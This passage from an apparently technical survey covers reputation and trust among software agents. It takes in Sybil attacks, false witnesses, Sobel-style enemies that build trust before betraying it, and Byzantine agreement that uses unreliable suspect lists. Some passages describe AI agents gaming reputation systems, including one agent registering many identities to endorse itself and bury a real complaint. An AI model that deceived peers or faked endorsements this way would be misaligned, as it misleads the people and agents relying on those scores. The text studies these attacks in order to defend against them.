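The arrangement that survives is "paying your dues", in which newcomers cooperate with established players, who usually cheat them in return. Anyone who misbehaves and takes a new name has to start again as a newcomer. If a tenth of the players leave each round, the average payoff is about 0.95, compared with 1 under permanent names. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium does noticeably better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes. Starting newcomers on small stakes is less efficient because nobody receives the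 value they give up, whereas established players benefit from the dues. Traders of *Magic* cards followed a similar custom, in which the person without a reputation mailed their card first.

The loss in this model is small because each newcomer owes dues for only one round, and the dues are just high enough to make changing names unprofitable. By that standard, requiring 35 checked jobs from a newcomer is justified only if a single fraud would be very profitable. An entry fee could replace the dues and let agents trust newcomers at once, but a fee high enough to deter rich cheats would also keep out honest people who are poor.

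Friedman and Resnick's preferred solution is an identifier that each person can obtain only once per community. An intermediary checks who is applying and signs a pseudonym without seeing it, like signing the outside of a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. Players can then trust a stranger who has one of these identifiers, because he cannot come back with another, and nobody learns his real name.

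A cheat can also hold many names at once. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) gave this attack its usual name. Ten honest peers using unsigned messages can reach agreement as long as fewer than a third of all participants are faulty. If one attacker registers five names, he controls a third of the fifteen apparent participants, and agreement is no longer guaranteed. With a generous starting score, the peers trust all five names immediately. A harsh starting score forces the attacker to build five records first, but it doesn't limit how many he can build.

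Douceur shows that without a central authority, an attacker can always pose as many peers, except under unrealistic conditions. An agent might demand a solved computing puzzle for each name, but an attacker with fifty times the power of the weakest honest machine can support fifty names. If the agent tests names at different times, the attacker can reuse the same machine for any number of them. Asking existing members to vouch for new ones also fails. If a new name needs q vouchers, an attacker who gets q names accepted can use them to vouch for any number of others.

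A certifying authority can prevent Sybil attacks by giving each person exactly one identity. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, this is the only approach that could eliminate the attacks completely, but somebody usually has to check applicants by hand, and the authority must also find and cancel lost or stolen identities. Certification also doesn't show how a stranger will behave. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK* that the signatures and wallet addresses AI agents use to identify themselves in online commerce do not reveal the agents' abilities or the policies they follow.

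### Judging a stranger by its group

An agent that has never met a peer may have met others like it. *Trust beyond reputation* (Liu, Datta and Rzadca, 2011) uses that experience, in the form of "stereotypes", to set a stranger's starting score. The agent groups its past partners by features such as location or occupation, adds up the good and bad interactions with each group, and calculates a beta score for the group as if it were one peer.

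Suppose an agent has had 40 interactions with machines in a certain data centre, 38 of them good, and 10 with machines that run an old program, 4 of them good. The group scores are 39/42, or 0.93, and 5/12, or 0.42. A stranger that belongs to both groups starts at 0.83, the average of the two scores weighted by the number of interactions.

Such a prior may have a reasonable average but too much weight. If the stranger belongs only to the data centre and inherits its full record, which other machines produced, it starts at Beta(39,3) and can fail six times before its score drops below 0.8. The record gives the average member's reliability but not how much members differ. If 93% of the machines are always right and the rest always wrong, a single failure proves that the stranger is one of those that are always wrong. Beta(1.86, 0.14) has the same average as the group's record but little weight,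 so one failure lowers the stranger's score to 0.62.

Group priors can lead agents to trust a dishonest machine because it is in a good data centre, or to distrust an honest one because its neighbours have cheated. Cheats also have a reason to move into the good data centre. Liu and colleagues assume that profiles are hard to forge. They expect agents to stop using features that are easy to fake, because those features will prove to be poor predictors, but this correction comes only after some agents have been cheated.

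Liu and colleagues split each group into partners who mostly behaved well and partners who mostly did not, to catch the dishonest member of an honest group. The agent then asks others how often their interactions with the stranger succeeded, and gives more weight to the subgroup whose success rate is closer to the reported one. If the good subgroup succeeds 95% of the time, the bad one succeeds 30% of the time, and other agents report 40% for the stranger, the bad subgroup gets about 85% of the weight. The stranger's score is then about 0.40, the same as the reported rate. The refined score matches the reported rate whenever that rate lies between the two subgroups' rates, so it is about as vulnerable to false reports as a plain average.

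In tests on product reviews from the website Epinions, group membership gave an adequate first guess about an unknown reviewer. Adding some reports about the reviewer's history made the estimates more accurate than those of standard trust models.

### Slander and false praise

Reports from third parties can save an agent from having to test every stranger itself. In the basic beta system, the agent adds other agents' counts to its own, which makes lying about a peer very effective. An honest peer that starts at Beta(1,1) and has ten successes scores 0.92, and two false complaints lower that to 0.79. False praise takes more invented reports, since a cheat with ten real failures needs 43 false successes to reach 0.8. If the system counts each failure five times to defend against cheats, each false complaint also counts five times.

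Even honest traders may not report what they saw. *Distributed Reputation Management for Electronic Commerce* reports that eBay ratings were almost always positive and that buyers' and sellers' ratings of each other were closely correlated, which suggests that people returned favours and took revenge. Friedman and Resnick mention a buyer who, after a mishap, received a cheque for more than he had paid and a request not to leave a negative comment.

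Jøsang and Ismail discount a report according to the witness's reputation. If a witness with eight good interactions and no bad ones reports 20 successes for a peer, the report counts as 5.3 successes. It counts as 1.4 if the witness also has eight bad interactions, and as zero if the witness has no record. The first witness's report can never count as more than eight successes, however many the witness claims.

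This protects against brand-new false identities but not against those that first build up a good record. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings by praising each other and making some honest sales. Liu and colleagues observe that a good trading record is also weak evidence of good judgement about other traders.

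Other systems therefore score witnesses on their reports. *A Survey on Trust Modeling from a Bayesian Perspective* (Liu, 2018) compares several. One ignores any opinion that is far from the average. This works only while most witnesses are honest, so an attacker with enough false identities can get the honest reports ignored instead. TRAVOS, a model for groups of cooperating software agents, learns which witnesses to believe from repeated dealings with each. It needs a long shared history with every witness, which a newcomer lacks, and it does not discount old reports.

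A model by Zhang and Cohen is designed to work with less history. Parmentier, Cohen and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Personalized multi-faceted trust modeling to determine trust links in social media*. The model gives each adviser two beta scores, a private one based on how often the adviser has agreed with the agent's own experience and a public one based on how often it has agreed with the majority. The private score gets more weight as the agent and the adviser share more experience. A newcomer therefore still depends mostly on the majority, which can be made up of fake advisers.

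Witnesses can also mislead by exaggerating how much they have seen. Wang and colleagues examine a measure, based on an idea from TRAVOS's designers, that penalises overconfidence so heavily that it marks good witnesses as bad. If a peer's record is 800 good interactions and 200 bad ones, a witness that reports 190 good and 60 bad is close to the true share of good interactions (0.76 against 0.80), yet the measure counts the report mostly against the witness. Wang and colleagues' replacement uses the average size of the error and rates the same report about 95% accurate.

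The replacement does little about exaggeration, though. Suppose the agent has seen two good outcomes and one bad one from a peer. The new formula gives an accuracy of 0.83 to a witness that reports 1,000 good and 1,000 bad outcomes, and 0.78 to one that reports five of each.

### Crowds of false witnesses

All these methods weaken when one liar can appear as many witnesses. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examines ERC-8004, a standard for registering AI agents on blockchains and publishing feedback about them. Most of the registered identities were placeholders, not working agents. The built-in score is a plain average, so one extreme rating, or repeated ratings from a single wallet, can move it. The study found widespread manipulation through false identities on all three blockchains it covered. It recommends accepting feedback only from verifiable interactions and making a score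 more expensive to change when more money depends on it.

False endorsements can also hide a real complaint. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example in which one agent registers many identities and uses them to endorse itself. Another agent vetting it sees many apparently satisfied partners and misses the one real complaint. The proposed control links every agent to a responsible person, so that a reputation system can disregard multiple endorsements from the same source.

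Where nobody can link identities to people, a system can start from a few peers that are already trusted. EigenTrust, a reputation system for file-sharing networks, calculates all peers' scores together and weights each peer's ratings by that peer's own score. Pre-trusted peers anchor the calculation, so a group of liars who praise only one another gains little. Liu and colleagues object that everyone has to trust these peers, that attackers will target them, and that nothing guarantees they will stay honest. A false prior about a pre-trusted peer therefore distorts scores across the whole network.

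*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) starts from each buyer's own payments instead of a common set of trusted peers. The paper studies 66 million payments by AI agents, worth $6.1 million in total, and rates a provider by the chains of payments that connect it to sellers the buyer already uses. One version measures how much can flow through those chains. Because the narrowest link limits the flow, an attacker gains nothing by adding false customers beyond that link and has to create real payments that reach the buyer's own network. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost 20% of what those buyers spent. The ratings were about 23 times harder to manipulate than those from a standard method based on similarity between buyers. However, an honest provider that nobody in the buyer's network has paid has no such chain, so it still needs someone to take the risk of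 paying it first.

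## Dishonest agents that earn trust before betraying it

A trust score treats a peer's past behaviour as a sample of its future behaviour. This fails if the peer is behaving well only until betrayal benefits it more. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models this as a game between a receiver, who must act on advice, and a sender, who may be a friend or an enemy. Senders become credible by giving accurate and valuable information, and an enemy may do this for a while and then exploit the receiver's trust.

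A two-round game shows how this works. In each round, an agent must answer a yes-or-no question it knows nothing about, and a peer that knows the answer gives advice. The agent loses 1 for a wrong answer in the first round and K for a wrong answer in the second. After each round, it finds out whether the peer told the truth. The peer is either a friend, which always tells the truth, or an enemy, which tries to maximize the agent's total loss. The agent's prior that the peer is a friend is above one half, so it starts by following the advice.

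If the enemy lies in the first round, the agent loses 1. The lie exposes the enemy, so the agent guesses in the second round and loses K/2 on average, for a total of 1 + K/2. If the enemy tells the truth first, the agent still trusts it in the second round and loses K if the enemy then lies. The enemy therefore does more damage by waiting whenever K is greater than 2.

When K is above 2, friends and enemies behave identically in the first round, so a truthful answer doesn't help the agent distinguish them. When K is below 2, an enemy lies immediately, so a truthful answer proves that the peer is a friend. A beta score would rise by the same amount in both cases. The strength of a good record as evidence depends on what the peer could have gained by cheating earlier, compared with what it can gain by cheating later.

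### When the peer is probably or certainly an enemy

If the prior that the peer is honest is below one half and enemies always lie, the agent should do the opposite of what the peer advises. But an enemy that expected this would tell the truth. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy, the enemy has to mix truth and lies.

Suppose the agent starts with a 0.4 probability that its peer is a friend, and the second round's stakes are K = 10 times the first's. An enemy tells the truth in the first round with probability 2/3, so the advice is right 80% of the time and the agent follows it. If the advice proves true, the probability of a friend rises to 0.5. The agent is then indifferent between following the second piece of advice and ignoring it, and follows it 60% of the time. At that rate, an enemy expects the same payoff of 6 from lying in the first round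 (1 + 5, since the agent can only guess in the second) as from waiting to lie (0.6 × 10). If the prior is below 0.25, the advice is worthless in both rounds.

| Prior that the peer is a friend | What an enemy does first (K = 10) | Agent's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0 |
| 0.9 | tells the truth | 1.0 |
| 0.6 | tells the truth | 4.0 |
| 0.4 | tells the truth two times in three | 5.2 |
| 0 | sends meaningless messages | 5.5 |

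With a prior of 0.9, a perfect test of the peer's type before the game would cut the expected loss from 1.0 to 0.55, because the agent could guess from the start whenever the peer was an enemy. In the table, an agent that wrongly treats a friend as an enemy loses 5.5 instead of 0, and one that wrongly trusts an enemy loses 10 instead of 5.5. False suspicion therefore adds slightly more loss than false trust (5.5 compared with 4.5), though this would change if following bad advice did more damage than a wrong guess.

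An agent that knows its peer is an enemy should ignore the peer's messages. Crawford (2019), in *Deceived while Rational*, explains that if an enemy's message carried information, the receiver could use it to do better, which would make the enemy worse off, so the enemy would prefer to send something uninformative. The known liar in the disk example was useful only because it mechanically reported the opposite of what it believed.

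Known enemies still deceive people. Before D-Day, the Allies placed a fake army in the Thames Estuary, the Germans overdefended Calais, and the Allies landed in Normandy. Assuming that an enemy's signals are always false can be as dangerous as believing them. In the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*, the general Kongming lights campfires on the road where he has set an ambush. His opponent, Cao Cao, assumes the fires are a trick, takes that road and is caught.

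*Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2003) explains such deceptions by including players who do not reason through the game. Suppose an enemy in the yes-or-no game sends one message to many agents, some of whom naively believe it. If more than half are naive, the enemy lies. The naive agents get the wrong answer, while the sophisticated ones do the opposite and get the right one. If fewer than half are naive, a predictable lie would help more agents than it hurt, so the enemy has to lie at random half the time. The naive agents then do no worse than by guessing. A naive majority also hurts agents that need a common decision, because the two groups reach opposite answers.

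A known enemy can do harm even if nobody believes it. If a protocol waits for eight votes out of ten and three peers are enemies, those three can stop it by not voting. They can also flood the network with more messages than the others can process. The honest peers can avoid the stall by leaving the enemies out of the count, but this is safe only if they all exclude the same peers.

### Long games and small doubts

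In a long game, even a slight chance that a peer is committed to some behaviour can be enough to make an uncommitted peer imitate that behaviour. An agent that thinks a peer is almost certainly dishonest may therefore be wrong to expect it to cheat straight away.

Kreps and Wilson proved a result of this kind in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982), about a chain store that faces a series of possible competitors, one in each of its markets. A competitor gets 0 if it stays out, b if it enters and the store gives way, and b − 1 if it enters and the store fights by starting a price war, where b is between 0 and 1. An ordinary store gets more than 1 if the competitor stays out, 0 if it gives way, and −1 if it fights.

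If everyone knows that the store is ordinary, it never fights. It gives way in the last market because there is nobody left to deter. Fighting in the market before that would therefore achieve nothing, and the same argument applies to every earlier market.

Now suppose the competitors think there is a small probability that the store is "strong", meaning that it prefers fighting to giving way. When n markets are left, including its own, a competitor stays out if this probability is greater than bⁿ. With b = 1/2, a probability of one in a thousand is enough to keep competitors out while ten or more markets remain. An ordinary store would fight any competitor that entered during this time, because giving way once would reveal that it isn't strong, and all the rest would then enter.

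An ordinary store stops consistently imitating a strong one near the end. If the prior probability that the store is strong is 0.1 and three markets remain, the next competitor enters. An ordinary store then fights with probability 1/3, and a fight raises the competitors' probability that the store is strong from 0.1 to 0.25. An ordinary store that cares little enough about future profits gives way to the first competitor.

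An agent that relies on a peer's advice needs to judge whether the peer is committed to honesty. A self-interested peer may tell the truth for most of a long exchange if being believed later is worth more to it than lying now. In that case, its early behavior is weak evidence of how it will behave in the last few rounds.

Kreps and Wilson credit Paul Milgrom with observing that reputation can survive even if every competitor knows the store is ordinary, as long as each doubts that the others know. The store may fight to impress competitors who might still be uncertain, and a competitor that expects this stays out. Ten agents that have each privately discovered a peer's dishonesty may therefore behave differently from ten agents that have announced it to one another.

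In *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982), potential entrants are unsure whether the store follows a simple rule, such as always fighting or always sharing the market. Even an arbitrarily small probability that it does can deter entry. Milgrom and Roberts point out that without some uncertainty of this kind, past behaviour is irrelevant for predicting future behaviour, however consistent it has been. An agent can therefore learn from a peer's track record only if it thinks that some peers do repeat what they have done before.

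### Lies that pass for mistakes

In the two-round game, a single lie exposes the enemy because the peer always knows the answer. But honest peers usually make some mistakes, so a dishonest peer's lie can pass as an error. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to advisers with imperfect information, such as financial commentators who trade on their own account. In their model, opportunists can manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out.

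The disk example shows how far a peer can pass off lies as honest mistakes. If the error rates and the 0.9 prior of honesty stay the same, but the agent can check each disk after the peer's report, one wrong report lowers the probability of honesty to 0.5, and one correct report brings it back to 0.9. A peer that alternates between truth and falsehood can keep the agent's belief moving between these two values forever. An agent that also considered peers that lie half the time would catch this one fairly quickly, but it would take longer to catch a peer that lied less often.

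A track record cannot fully solve the problem, so Benabou and Laroque suggest removing the motive to deceive. They conclude that rules against trading by insiders may be needed where truthfulness is hard to verify.

*Repeated communication with private lying costs* (Pei, 2023) shows that a sender can keep lying even when its record is perfectly visible. A long-lived sender advises a series of receivers on whether to invest in projects, and each receiver sees all the past advice and how it turned out. Suppose 30% of projects are good. A receiver gains 1 by investing in a good project and loses 1 by investing in a bad one, while the sender gains 1 from any investment. The sender also bears a psychological cost c each time it lies. In the main case, c is below 1, so the sender would mislead any receiver who simply believed its advice.

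If everyone knows c, the sender's average payoff can't exceed 0.3, which it could get by always being honest. If it could bind itself to a policy, it would recommend every good project and three in seven of the bad ones. Its recommendations would then be right half the time, just enough for receivers to follow them. The sender would get 0.6 − 0.3c, and the receivers would gain nothing overall.

Pei proves that a very patient sender can come close to this payoff without binding itself, as long as c is private and receivers think it might be nearly 1. The sender builds a reputation by imitating the most scrupulous type that receivers consider possible. It limits its lies so that receivers keep listening, whereas Sobel's enemy uses up its reputation in one betrayal.

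However, a more favourable prior does not always help the liar. Suppose receivers also think the sender might be someone who would never lie, and the sender can only make recommendations, not state its type. Scrupulous senders can then do well by imitating the one who never lies, which makes it harder for the others to lie and still pass as scrupulous. If the strongest possible aversion to lying is above a certain level, the less scrupulous senders can no longer get their best payoff.

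Pei calls the main result a proof of concept because it covers a special class of games. Other models need different assumptions to reach the same payoff. *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty* relies on some chance that the sender is a type committed to acting predictably. In *Persuasion for the Long-Run* (Best and Quigley, 2016), the sender is honest today only so that people will believe it tomorrow, and it cannot reach the payoff unless the best policy is itself honest.

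### Well-meaning advisers who distort their advice

Concern for reputation can also make a well-meaning peer lie. In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) considers an adviser who wants exactly what the receiver wants, but whom the receiver suspects of bias towards one answer. His example is a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a bad policy. If she says so, people may think she is racist and discount her advice on everything else.

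Suppose a peer that inspects old disks might secretly be selling replacements, in which case it always says "failed". The prior probability that it is unbiased is 0.9, and an unbiased peer reports what it finds and is right 90% of the time. If the peer says "failed", the probability that it is unbiased falls to 0.89 if the disk has failed and to 0.47 if it hasn't. If it says "working", the probability rises to 1, even if the disk turns out to have failed.

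An unbiased peer that finds a failed disk can therefore improve its reputation by saying the disk works, and it wants a good reputation so that the agent will believe its later advice. Morris proves that if the later decisions matter enough, the first-round advice carries no information. The more often unbiased advisers avoid the suspicious answer, the more giving it damages an adviser's reputation, until biased advisers have no reason to give it either.

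This adviser stops being honest because the receiver suspects it of dishonesty. False suspicion then makes the receiver ignore good advice and may also lead the peer to stop offering it.

The result assumes that the adviser cares about outcomes but not about lying itself, that the receiver can't reward accuracy, and that the adviser can't prove what it saw. The distortion need not arise in Sobel's model, where the enemy wants the receiver to be wrong in either direction, so neither answer is suspicious in itself. In practice, an agent can address the problem by asking its peer for evidence it can check. If the peer can attach the disk's error log, saying "failed" no longer has to damage its reputation.

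Tracking reputation also has benefits in Morris's model. Biased advisers lie less, and the receiver learns which advisers are biased. If the first decision matters more than the later one, well-meaning advisers can remain truthful, and the receiver is better off for tracking reputation. But if the later decision matters much more, all of these benefits can disappear because no one's early advice conveys any information.

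### Starting with small stakes

An agent that controls the stakes can try to expose enemies while little is at risk. In the yes-or-no game, a lie now earns the enemy the current stake and half of the next one, while a lie in the next round earns all of the next stake. The enemy therefore prefers to lie now if the next stake is less than twice the current one. If every stake is less than twice the one before it, the enemy lies in the first round.

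Stakes that grow by 90% a round can rise from 1 to 100 in nine rounds and still expose an enemy at the start. A long trial at constant low stakes is much less efficient. If the stake stays at 1 and then jumps to 100, the enemy would rather tell the truth for as many as 98 rounds and then lie when the stake reaches 100.

This calculation assumes that the agent still has to answer the later questions after exposing the enemy, so exposure prevents only half of the later damage. If the agent can drop an exposed peer and lose nothing more, a patient enemy will wait whenever the stakes are about to rise.

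In *Starting small in project choice*, Hua and Watson (2022) study this harder case with peers that prefer earlier gains. In each period, one party chooses how large a project to entrust to a peer. If the peer cooperates, both gain in proportion to the project's size. If it betrays the first party, it gains x times the size, the first party takes a loss, and the relationship ends. Only the peer knows its x.

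Suppose a gain in the next period is worth 90% of the same gain now. Cooperating forever on projects of constant size is then worth ten times the gain from one period, so any peer with x above 10 will eventually betray. A peer with x = 20 will betray now if projects are growing by less than about 5.6% a period. A peer with x = 12 is less tempted by an immediate gain and will betray now only if growth is below about 1.9%. If projects start at a hundredth of full size, reaching full size takes about 85 periods at 5.6% growth and 250 at 1.9%, so peers that are only slightly dishonest take the longest to expose.

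In Hua and Watson's equilibrium, projects start small and gradually grow to full size, and cooperation with good peers is possible whatever the mix of types. *Starting Small and Commitment* similarly finds that when partners are unsure of each other, good partners can build up cooperation however pessimistic they are at first. On these results, an agent with a low prior has reason to begin with a smaller task but need not refuse the peer altogether.

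Small stakes can also keep a biased peer behaving well instead of exposing it. In *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020), the receiver is the party with hidden motives. The sender shares accurate information as long as the receiver has always used it as the sender wished. Both benefit from keeping this going, so the stakes rise in a way that leaves a biased receiver indifferent between behaving well and revealing itself. The greater the possible conflict of interest, the smaller the first stakes and the faster they grow.

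People learn to use rising stakes. Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2019), in *Building rational cooperation on their own*, had students play a two-round game in which each could keep some tokens or give the other player three times as many. Pairs earned most when the second round held about 60% of the total stakes. When it held more, players were too tempted to keep their tokens. Players who could propose how to divide the stakes between rounds moved towards the 60% split over repeated games, and they earned more from it than players who were assigned it at random.

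Starting with small stakes requires control over the stakes, which agents often lack. In Sobel's main model the importance of each decision is random, and only in a variant about loans can a lender start small and increase the amount. If an agent's first question to a new peer is whether to delete its only backup, it has no smaller question to start with. Agents also have to consider the total damage a peer could do at once. A peer that does small jobs for a hundred agents can betray all of them on the same day, although each agent sees only its own small stake.

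## Reaching agreement faster with a list of suspected peers

Many networks run a security monitor that flags members whose traffic looks suspicious. The monitor will sometimes flag an honest machine for unusual but harmless traffic, or miss an intruder that behaves well until it attacks, like the enemy in Sobel's model. Ben-David (2026), in *Decoupling Faults from Uncertainty*, accepts that practical detectors generally cannot guarantee a limit on their errors against such intruders.

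In *Byzantine Agreement with Predictions* (2025), Ben-David, Dzulfikar, Ellen and Gilbert showed that processes can use an unreliable list of suspected peers to agree sooner when the list is accurate. They still agree correctly if the list is worthless, and take about as long as they would have without it.

### Counting the errors in a list

The model assumes a synchronous network. Each of the n processes starts with an input value and a classification prediction, which is a string of n bits, one for each process. A 1 marks a process as honest, meaning that it follows the protocol, and a 0 marks it as faulty. Processes may hold different predictions, with no guarantee of accuracy. The predictions contain no probabilities, so an agent that thinks a peer is honest with probability 0.55 and one that thinks so with probability 0.95 would probably both write 1.

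B, the total number of wrong bits in the honest processes' lists, measures the quality of the predictions. Each wrong bit marks either a faulty process as honest or an honest process as faulty. B excludes the faulty processes' lists because those processes can misreport them.

Suppose a system has 30 faulty processes and 70 honest ones, and each honest process is wrong about three peers. Then B is 70 × 3 = 210, out of 7,000 bits. If each honest process trusts two faulty peers and suspects one honest peer, 140 of the errors are false trust and 70 are false suspicion. B counts both kinds equally, although they have different effects. The processes know neither B nor f, the actual number of faulty processes.

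### Voting on the lists

The algorithm begins with a vote in which every process sends its list to all the others. Each process then classifies a peer as honest if more than half of the n lists do. A faulty process can send different lists to different peers, so honest processes may still classify the same peer differently.

In a system of 100 processes, 30 of them faulty, a peer needs 51 votes to be classified as honest. If at least 51 honest processes trust the peer, every honest process classifies it as honest. If at most 20 do, every honest process classifies it as faulty, because the 30 faulty processes can raise its total to no more than 50. If between 21 and 50 do, the faulty processes can make some honest processes classify the peer as honest and others classify it as faulty.

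For any process to misclassify an honest peer, at least 20 bits must therefore be wrong, and for a faulty peer at least 21. So 210 wrong bits can cause at most ten misclassifications. More generally, as long as the faulty processes are a fixed fraction below half of the total, each misclassification requires a number of wrong bits proportional to n, so the number of misclassified processes, k, is at most of the order of B/n.

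The vote corrects errors much better when they are spread across many peers than when they are concentrated on a few. If the 210 errors fall evenly on all 100 peers, only two or three honest processes are wrong about each peer, and the vote corrects every error. If all 70 honest processes copy their lists from one monitor that is wrong about three peers, they also make 210 errors, but the vote corrects none of them. As with the three disk inspectors, the difference is whether the testimony is independent or copied, and B is the same in both cases.

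### Choosing leaders and guessing the error

The processes must next turn their classifications into a decision. In the king protocol described by Katz, leaders take turns, and one turn with an honest leader brings all the honest processes to the same value. If the order of leaders is fixed, the first 30 may all be faulty. Ben-David and colleagues instead have each process start with the peers it classifies as honest, so it should reach an honest leader sooner.

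The leader helps only if every process follows the same one, and a single misclassification can prevent that. Suppose one process has the order 4, 7, 9, 12, while another has classified process 4 as faulty and has the order 7, 9, 12. On the first turn they follow 4 and 7, on the second 7 and 9, and on the third 9 and 12. They trust nearly the same peers but never follow the same one on the same turn. The 2025 protocol without signatures tolerates such shifts only while k is at most on the order of √n.

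A standard early-stopping protocol runs alongside this, ignoring the predictions and finishing in a number of rounds that depends on f. The processes don't know how large B/n and f are, or which is smaller, so they start by guessing that the number of misclassified or faulty processes is at most 1. They give both methods time proportional to that guess, and if neither succeeds, they double the guess and try again. The guesses never add up to more than about four times the true number, so the failed attempts waste little time. If the true number is 10, for example, the guesses are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which add up to 31.

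### Why bad predictions cannot cause a wrong decision

An attempt that runs out of time can leave honest processes with different results, and so can one that relies on bad lists. The algorithm protects itself with graded consensus, a weaker and quicker form of agreement. Each process puts in a value and gets back a value and a grade of 0 or 1, with two guarantees:

- If all honest processes put in the same value, they all get it back with grade 1.
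- If any honest process gets a value with grade 1, every honest process gets that value, though perhaps with grade 0.

The processes run graded consensus before each method and adopt the method's result only if their grade is 0. Once all the honest processes hold the same value, they all get grade 1 and ignore the leaders' proposals. A list full of errors can therefore prevent a method from producing agreement, but it cannot undo existing agreement. For the same reason, it cannot violate validity, since if all the honest processes start with 0, none of them ever adopts 1.

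A process decides when it gets grade 1 at the end of an attempt. Every other honest process then holds the same value and will get grade 1 in the next attempt. The first process stays for that attempt to help the others finish. Termination does not depend on the lists, because the guess eventually grows large enough for the early-stopping protocol to succeed.

Bob, in the three-process example, had no such protection against a wrong belief. Here the predictions affect only whose proposals the processes consider first.

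### How many rounds the predictions save

Ben-David and colleagues prove that their algorithm finishes in on the order of min(B/n + 1, f) rounds. In the example, B/n + 1 is 3.1 and f is 30, so the predictions reduce the figure from 30 to about 3. Both numbers leave out constant factors, so neither is an actual count of rounds.

They also prove that no deterministic algorithm can do better, apart from constant factors. An adversary needs about n wrong bits to hide one faulty process from all the honest ones, and each hidden process can add another round. In the example, the 210 wrong bits are enough to make all 70 honest processes trust the same three faulty peers. Even if the lists correctly expose the other 27 and everyone ignores them, the remaining 73 processes must still reach agreement without knowing which three are faulty. A deterministic protocol that tolerates t faults needs t +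 1 rounds in the worst case, so this takes at least four.

Without signatures, the 2025 algorithm achieves its bound only if B is at most of the order of n^1.5, because k must not exceed the order of √n. With more errors, it is still correct but takes a number of rounds of the order of f. The proportion of bits that can be wrong within the limit on B shrinks as networks grow. If 70% of processes are honest and we ignore constants, it is about 14% when n is 100, but only 1.4% when n is 10,000. A monitor with a 5% error rate at both sizes would therefore meet the limit in the small network and exceed it in the large one. The version with signatures has no such limit, but it sends many more messages.

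### Why accurate predictions do not make messages much cheaper

Ben-David and colleagues prove that accurate lists do not reduce the number of messages needed, at least in order of magnitude. Even when every prediction is correct, a deterministic protocol that must also work when predictions are wrong needs on the order of n + t² messages, where t is the number of faults it tolerates. If t is a fixed share of n, this is on the order of n², the same as without predictions.

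The reasoning resembles Dolev and Reischuk's classical argument for protocols without predictions. Suppose a protocol for 100 processes must tolerate 30 faults, and 15 processes are faulty. Every honest process's list correctly marks those 15, and each of them behaves like an honest process that never receives any messages. Sending messages to processes marked as faulty seems wasteful.

Suppose at most 15 honest processes send messages to X, one of the 15 faulty suspects. In a second situation, X is honest and those senders are faulty, but their only fault is withholding their messages to X. The other 14 suspects are still faulty and also send X nothing, so there are at most 29 faults. The remaining honest processes receive the same messages as before and reach the same decision. X receives no messages, so its decision cannot depend on theirs and will differ for some inputs.

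To rule this out, at least 16 honest processes must write to each of the 15 suspects, for a total of at least 240 messages, or roughly t²/4. The honest processes must send these messages even when their suspicions are right, because a falsely suspected peer would still need to learn the decision.

The argument fails if the number of errors in a list is known to be limited. Ben-David shows that if every honest process's list is guaranteed to contain few errors, the number of messages can fall below the order of n², but the protocol's correctness then depends on that guarantee.

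### Electing leaders within groups

The 2025 algorithm sent close to this minimum number of messages, but the messages were long. In the vote, each of the n processes sends a list of n bits to n recipients, which takes n³ bits in total, or a million bits for 100 processes. *Communication Efficient Byzantine Agreement with Predictions* (Dzulfikar and Gilbert, 2026) removed the limit on B and reduced the number of bits sent. A later revision with Dufay improved the results further.

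The method divides the processes into groups that every process can compute in advance, and each group supplies one leader. A misclassified process can spoil the choice of leader only in its own group, whereas in a single ordered list it shifts every later position.

Suppose ten of the 100 processes are misclassified and the processes form 30 groups of three or four. The 30 faulty processes can fill at most ten groups, and the misclassified ones can appear in at most ten others. That leaves at least ten groups that have an honest member and no misclassified ones. The honest processes all choose the same honest leader in each of these groups if they take the lowest-numbered member that more than half of all processes trust.

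With signatures, one such group is enough. The leaders take turns, and the protocol succeeds when everyone follows the same honest leader.

Without signatures, the leaders form a committee that runs an ordinary agreement protocol, and every process adopts the value that most of the committee reports. Honest processes may disagree about who holds some committee seats, and those seats count as faulty, so more than two-thirds of the seats must go to honest processes that everyone recognises. Ten out of thirty would be far too few. The revised paper solves this with overlapping groups based on a graph that spreads the faulty processes very evenly. If there are enough groups for the number of misclassified processes, at least five-sixths of the groups have an honest majority and no member that is misclassified or close to it.

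To save bits, a process now sends the members of each group only the names of the ten lowest-numbered members it trusts, instead of sending its whole list to everyone. The members count these votes and announce a leader, and everyone accepts the leader that a majority of the group announces.

Leaving out the other names can make an election fail, but only if the lists contain many errors. In a network of 100, if a group's lowest-numbered honest member is not close to being misclassified, at least 60 honest processes trust it. It can fall short of 51 votes only if at least ten of those processes left it out and each named ten lower-numbered members instead. Those lower-numbered members must all be faulty, so the failure requires at least 100 wrong bits. If each process belonged to only one group, 210 wrong bits could make at most two elections fail this way. With overlapping groups, this limit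 is larger by a constant factor.

The revised protocol without signatures works for any number of prediction errors, tolerates faults up to the usual limit of fewer than n/3, and sends on the order of n² bits, ignoring logarithmic factors. The first version needed on the order of n^2.5 bits and worked only if fewer than one-sixth of the peers were faulty.

In the version with signatures, each process sends a signature to every peer it trusts. A peer that collects signatures from more than half of the processes can combine them into a short proof that it is widely trusted. After this exchange, every process can work out all the groups' leaders without sending any more messages.

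### A simpler protocol and its actual speed

The overlapping groups require an elaborate graph, which the processes must rebuild whenever the membership changes. *A Simple Phase-King Protocol with Predictions* (Giannoulea, Papadoulis and colleagues, 2026) returns to ordered lists and deals directly with processes that are out of step. In each iteration, processes first follow a leader from a fixed order and then one chosen from the predictions. The fixed order replaces the separate early-stopping protocol.

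To choose the second leader, each process announces a candidate, starting with the lowest-numbered peer that it classifies as honest. Two rules then bring the processes together:

- A process jumps ahead to the highest candidate on its list that at least t + 1 announcements for peers on its list have reached or passed. At most t of them are lies, so at least one honest process has already got that far.
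- It moves on from its chosen candidate, for the next iteration, once at least 2t + 1 announcements have reached or passed that candidate.

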